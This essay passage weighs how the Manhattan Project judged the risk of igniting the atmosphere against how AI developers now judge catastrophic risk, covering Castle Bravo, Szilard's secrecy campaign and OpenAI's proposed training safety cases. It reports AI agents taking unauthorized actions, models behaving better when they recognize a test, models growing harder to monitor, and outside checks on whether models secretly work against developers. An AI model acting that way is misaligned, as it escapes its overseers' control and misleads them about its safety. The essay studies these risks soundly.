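The report's conclusion was more tentative than Bethe's later statements. On his blog Restricted Data, Wellerstein quotes its closing lines, which call further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. He finds this less secure than one might wish, since the same scientists were trying to build weapons thousands of times more powerful than the first bomb. Physicists outside the project could not check the report for mistakes. It circulated at Los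 Alamos, but the government kept it classified until 1973, according to Nautilus.

Even if a calculation shows that a disaster is impossible, some risk remains because the calculation may be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also 1%. The overall risk is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 100 in a million, which is more than thirty times the limit of three in a million that Buck attributed to Compton. To get below that limit under the same assumption about the chance of disaster, the physicists would have needed to be at least 99.97% sure that they had made no serious mistake.

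Ord cites the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, an early American hydrogen bomb test, as evidence against such confidence. Scientists at Los Alamos predicted a yield of about five megatons, or five million tons of TNT. The actual yield was about three times as large, because a fuel ingredient they had expected to contribute nothing released more energy than the one they were relying on. Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, an account from the time, reports that fallout poisoned several hundred people. Because this harm came from a peacetime test, Castle Bravo is also a real, if limited, example of development itself being dangerous.

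The scientists who predicted Castle Bravo's yield in 1954 had worked on the problem for longer than Teller's group had worked on the atmosphere, and they knew more about fusion. An error by a factor of three would also more than use up a margin of 1.6. But the predicted yield was a best guess, which could easily be too high or too low, while the physicists studying the atmosphere made assumptions that favored ignition and still found that the reaction would die out. Castle Bravo is also famous because the mistake was so bad, so it doesn't tell us how often such errors happen. It does show that excellent physicists could overlook an entire source of energy, and cautious assumptions don't protect against something nobody has thought of.

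### A few people deciding for everyone

The comparison with AI is worth taking seriously more because of how the decision was made than because of the size of the danger. A small group judged in secret whether its own work might kill everyone, and it had a strong interest in finding that it wouldn't. Ord thinks wartime patriotism left the physicists open to motivated thinking, and that arguably no single nation, let alone a handful of scientists, should have decided for everyone else that the checking had been good enough.

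The same conditions exist in AI, with a commercial motive added, because the people who know most about an unreleased model work for the company that hopes to sell it. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The public is much better informed than it was in 1942, because AI researchers have argued openly about extinction for years, but outsiders still can't inspect most of the evidence.

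Germany provides a second case, though the evidence is thin. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear reaction could be kept under control with certainty or might continue without end, and getting no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was unhappy at the thought that the earth might become a glowing star under his rule, but sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire. At least two programmes therefore faced a question of this kind, and only one is known to have done the work to answer it. This suggests that one developer's good sense is a weak safeguard when several developers face the same risk.

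### Nitrogen does not react to being tested

The physicists could answer Teller's question because they had a theory that bounded the danger. They only had to compare an upper estimate of the energy gained with the energy lost, which they could estimate well because the physics of radiation was well understood. The same answer applied to every bomb up to a very large size.

AI developers have no safety argument as strong as the physicists' calculation. No quantity like the safety factor shows that a model with certain abilities will stay under control, and an assurance about one model may not hold for the next. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI admitted that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", where alignment means training a model to act as its developers intend. This difference is critical because the 1942 episode ended well only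 thanks to the theory, which people leave out when they tell the story to suggest that fears about AI will also prove groundless.

Another difference is that AI agents choose actions in pursuit of a goal, while a bomb does nothing on its own initiative. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their agents had taken actions nobody had authorized, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during the test than afterwards, whereas nitrogen behaves the same way whether or not a physicist is measuring it. Even a long record of good results is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a physical material.

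AI developers can learn from agents' misbehaviour when it does limited damage. The physicists had no such advantage, because the atmosphere could not have ignited on a small scale. After the failures it described in July, OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests based on them and then restored limited access. This works as long as the failures stay small and people notice them. In its November statement, OpenAI warned that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

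### Safety cases

AI developers have begun to offer safety cases in place of a calculation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can see where the argument might fail.

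On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed applying the idea to development as well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

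The documents would cover how developers train a model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would keep unalterable records of what agents do and track whether models recognize that they are being tested. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deploying a model inside or outside the company. According to the journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a dissent with any flaws they find in the argument and a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

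This is close to what Ord thinks the Manhattan Project should have done. He suggests that a "red team" could have made the strongest case against going ahead, and that a separate group of physicists could have worked independently to see whether they reached the same conclusion. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI also signed agreements in November to give four independent organizations access. One, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Zvi welcomes the choice of organizations but objects that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

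So OpenAI's procedure, if the company follows it, is better than the one the physicists had. Its evidence is much weaker. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how much such an argument has to establish. It concerns an AI system trained to be honest by debating, and it rests on four claims:

1. The system has become good at the debating game.
2. Being good at the game means that it is mostly honest.
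3. It will not become much less honest once people are using it.
4. People use it where some errors are tolerable.

All four have to hold, so if each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole argument holds with a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Even this is generous, since the sketch depends on unsolved research problems. If the argument fails, the developer has not shown that a catastrophe won't happen, though one may still not happen. But no safety case of this kind could show that the risk is anywhere near a limit like three in a million.

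Since OpenAI can't prove that a model will behave, it relies heavily on limiting what the model can reach. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is sensible, but Rebecca Gibbons doubts that anyone could guard such models as securely as warheads, and her doubt applies here too. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi writes that he doesn't know whether the safety-case proposal would be enough, but that carrying it out in full would be "miles ahead" of present practice.

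That seems a fair judgement of the safety cases, but it leaves Compton's question open. He at least had a limit in mind before he knew the answer, if Buck's account is right. OpenAI's statement of 30 November is a step towards setting such a limit. It proposes requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and limiting how far AI surpasses people, because something vastly beyond our understanding may be beyond our control. It doesn't specify what chance of disaster would be too high. Without such a figure or an equivalent, a company under pressure can decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

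### What Szilard's warnings achieved

If developers can't calculate the danger, governments have to rely more on the scientists who warn of it. Leo Szilard is the usual example of such a scientist who was right. In a 72-page study for MIRI in 2015, Katja Grace examined whether he had really foreseen nuclear weapons and reduced the risk from them. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes her conclusions and warns that nobody had separately vetted them.

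Leo Szilard did very well as a forecaster. He predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, that it could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs might matter in the conflict with Germany. These predictions concerned the next several years, and eminent colleagues disagreed with him at the time. But Grace chose him when he was already known as a success, so his record is subject to the same selection effect as the bomb.

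Szilard's efforts to act on his predictions had mixed results. In 1934 he secretly patented the chain reaction. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asks how this could have helped, since a patent usually makes an idea more public. In her study, she could not establish whether he wanted to hide the idea or interest the military in it, and the patent did neither.

His campaign to stop physicists from publishing did more, getting many sensitive results withheld, and his example seems to have encouraged others. The campaign largely collapsed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. The paper appeared on 22 April 1939 and prompted several governments to start nuclear programmes. One week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

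Ord describes another case of secrecy from May 1940, when the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper on the element now called plutonium and asked whether he should publish it. Szilard saw its importance for a bomb more clearly than Turner did, and Turner agreed to wait. If Szilard had not been known for worrying about secrecy, the paper would probably have appeared and pointed other countries towards the cheaper of the two routes to a bomb.

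The two episodes differ in how many people had to agree. Turner was one man asking for advice, while keeping the chain reaction secret required every capable laboratory to cooperate, and one refusal was enough to end the secrecy. Researchers who hope to keep a dangerous AI method secret have the same problem. They may delay its spread if they find it early, when few others are close to finding it.

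Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, on average across the ways events might have gone. They may have made little difference in practice, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Like Wellerstein, she doubts that the committee Roosevelt set up after the 1939 letter caused the American work to speed up later.

Szilard predicted the physics better than he predicted what governments would do with it. He pressed for an American bomb because he feared a German one, then in 1945 petitioned against its use on Japan. His petition failed, as did Niels Bohr's plan to bring in the Soviet Union. Ord concludes that the atomic scientists as a group foresaw the major issues and had some notable successes, but did not obviously do good overall.

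Senior reviewers under OpenAI's guidelines can stop a training run themselves, whereas Szilard could only ask people to stop. In September the company paused training of its most capable models and cancelled a release. It made both decisions after people had seen problems, but Szilard gave his warnings before any had appeared. A reviewer who wants to stop a run that early will have a harder time persuading colleagues, because there is no equation like the one that persuaded Teller.
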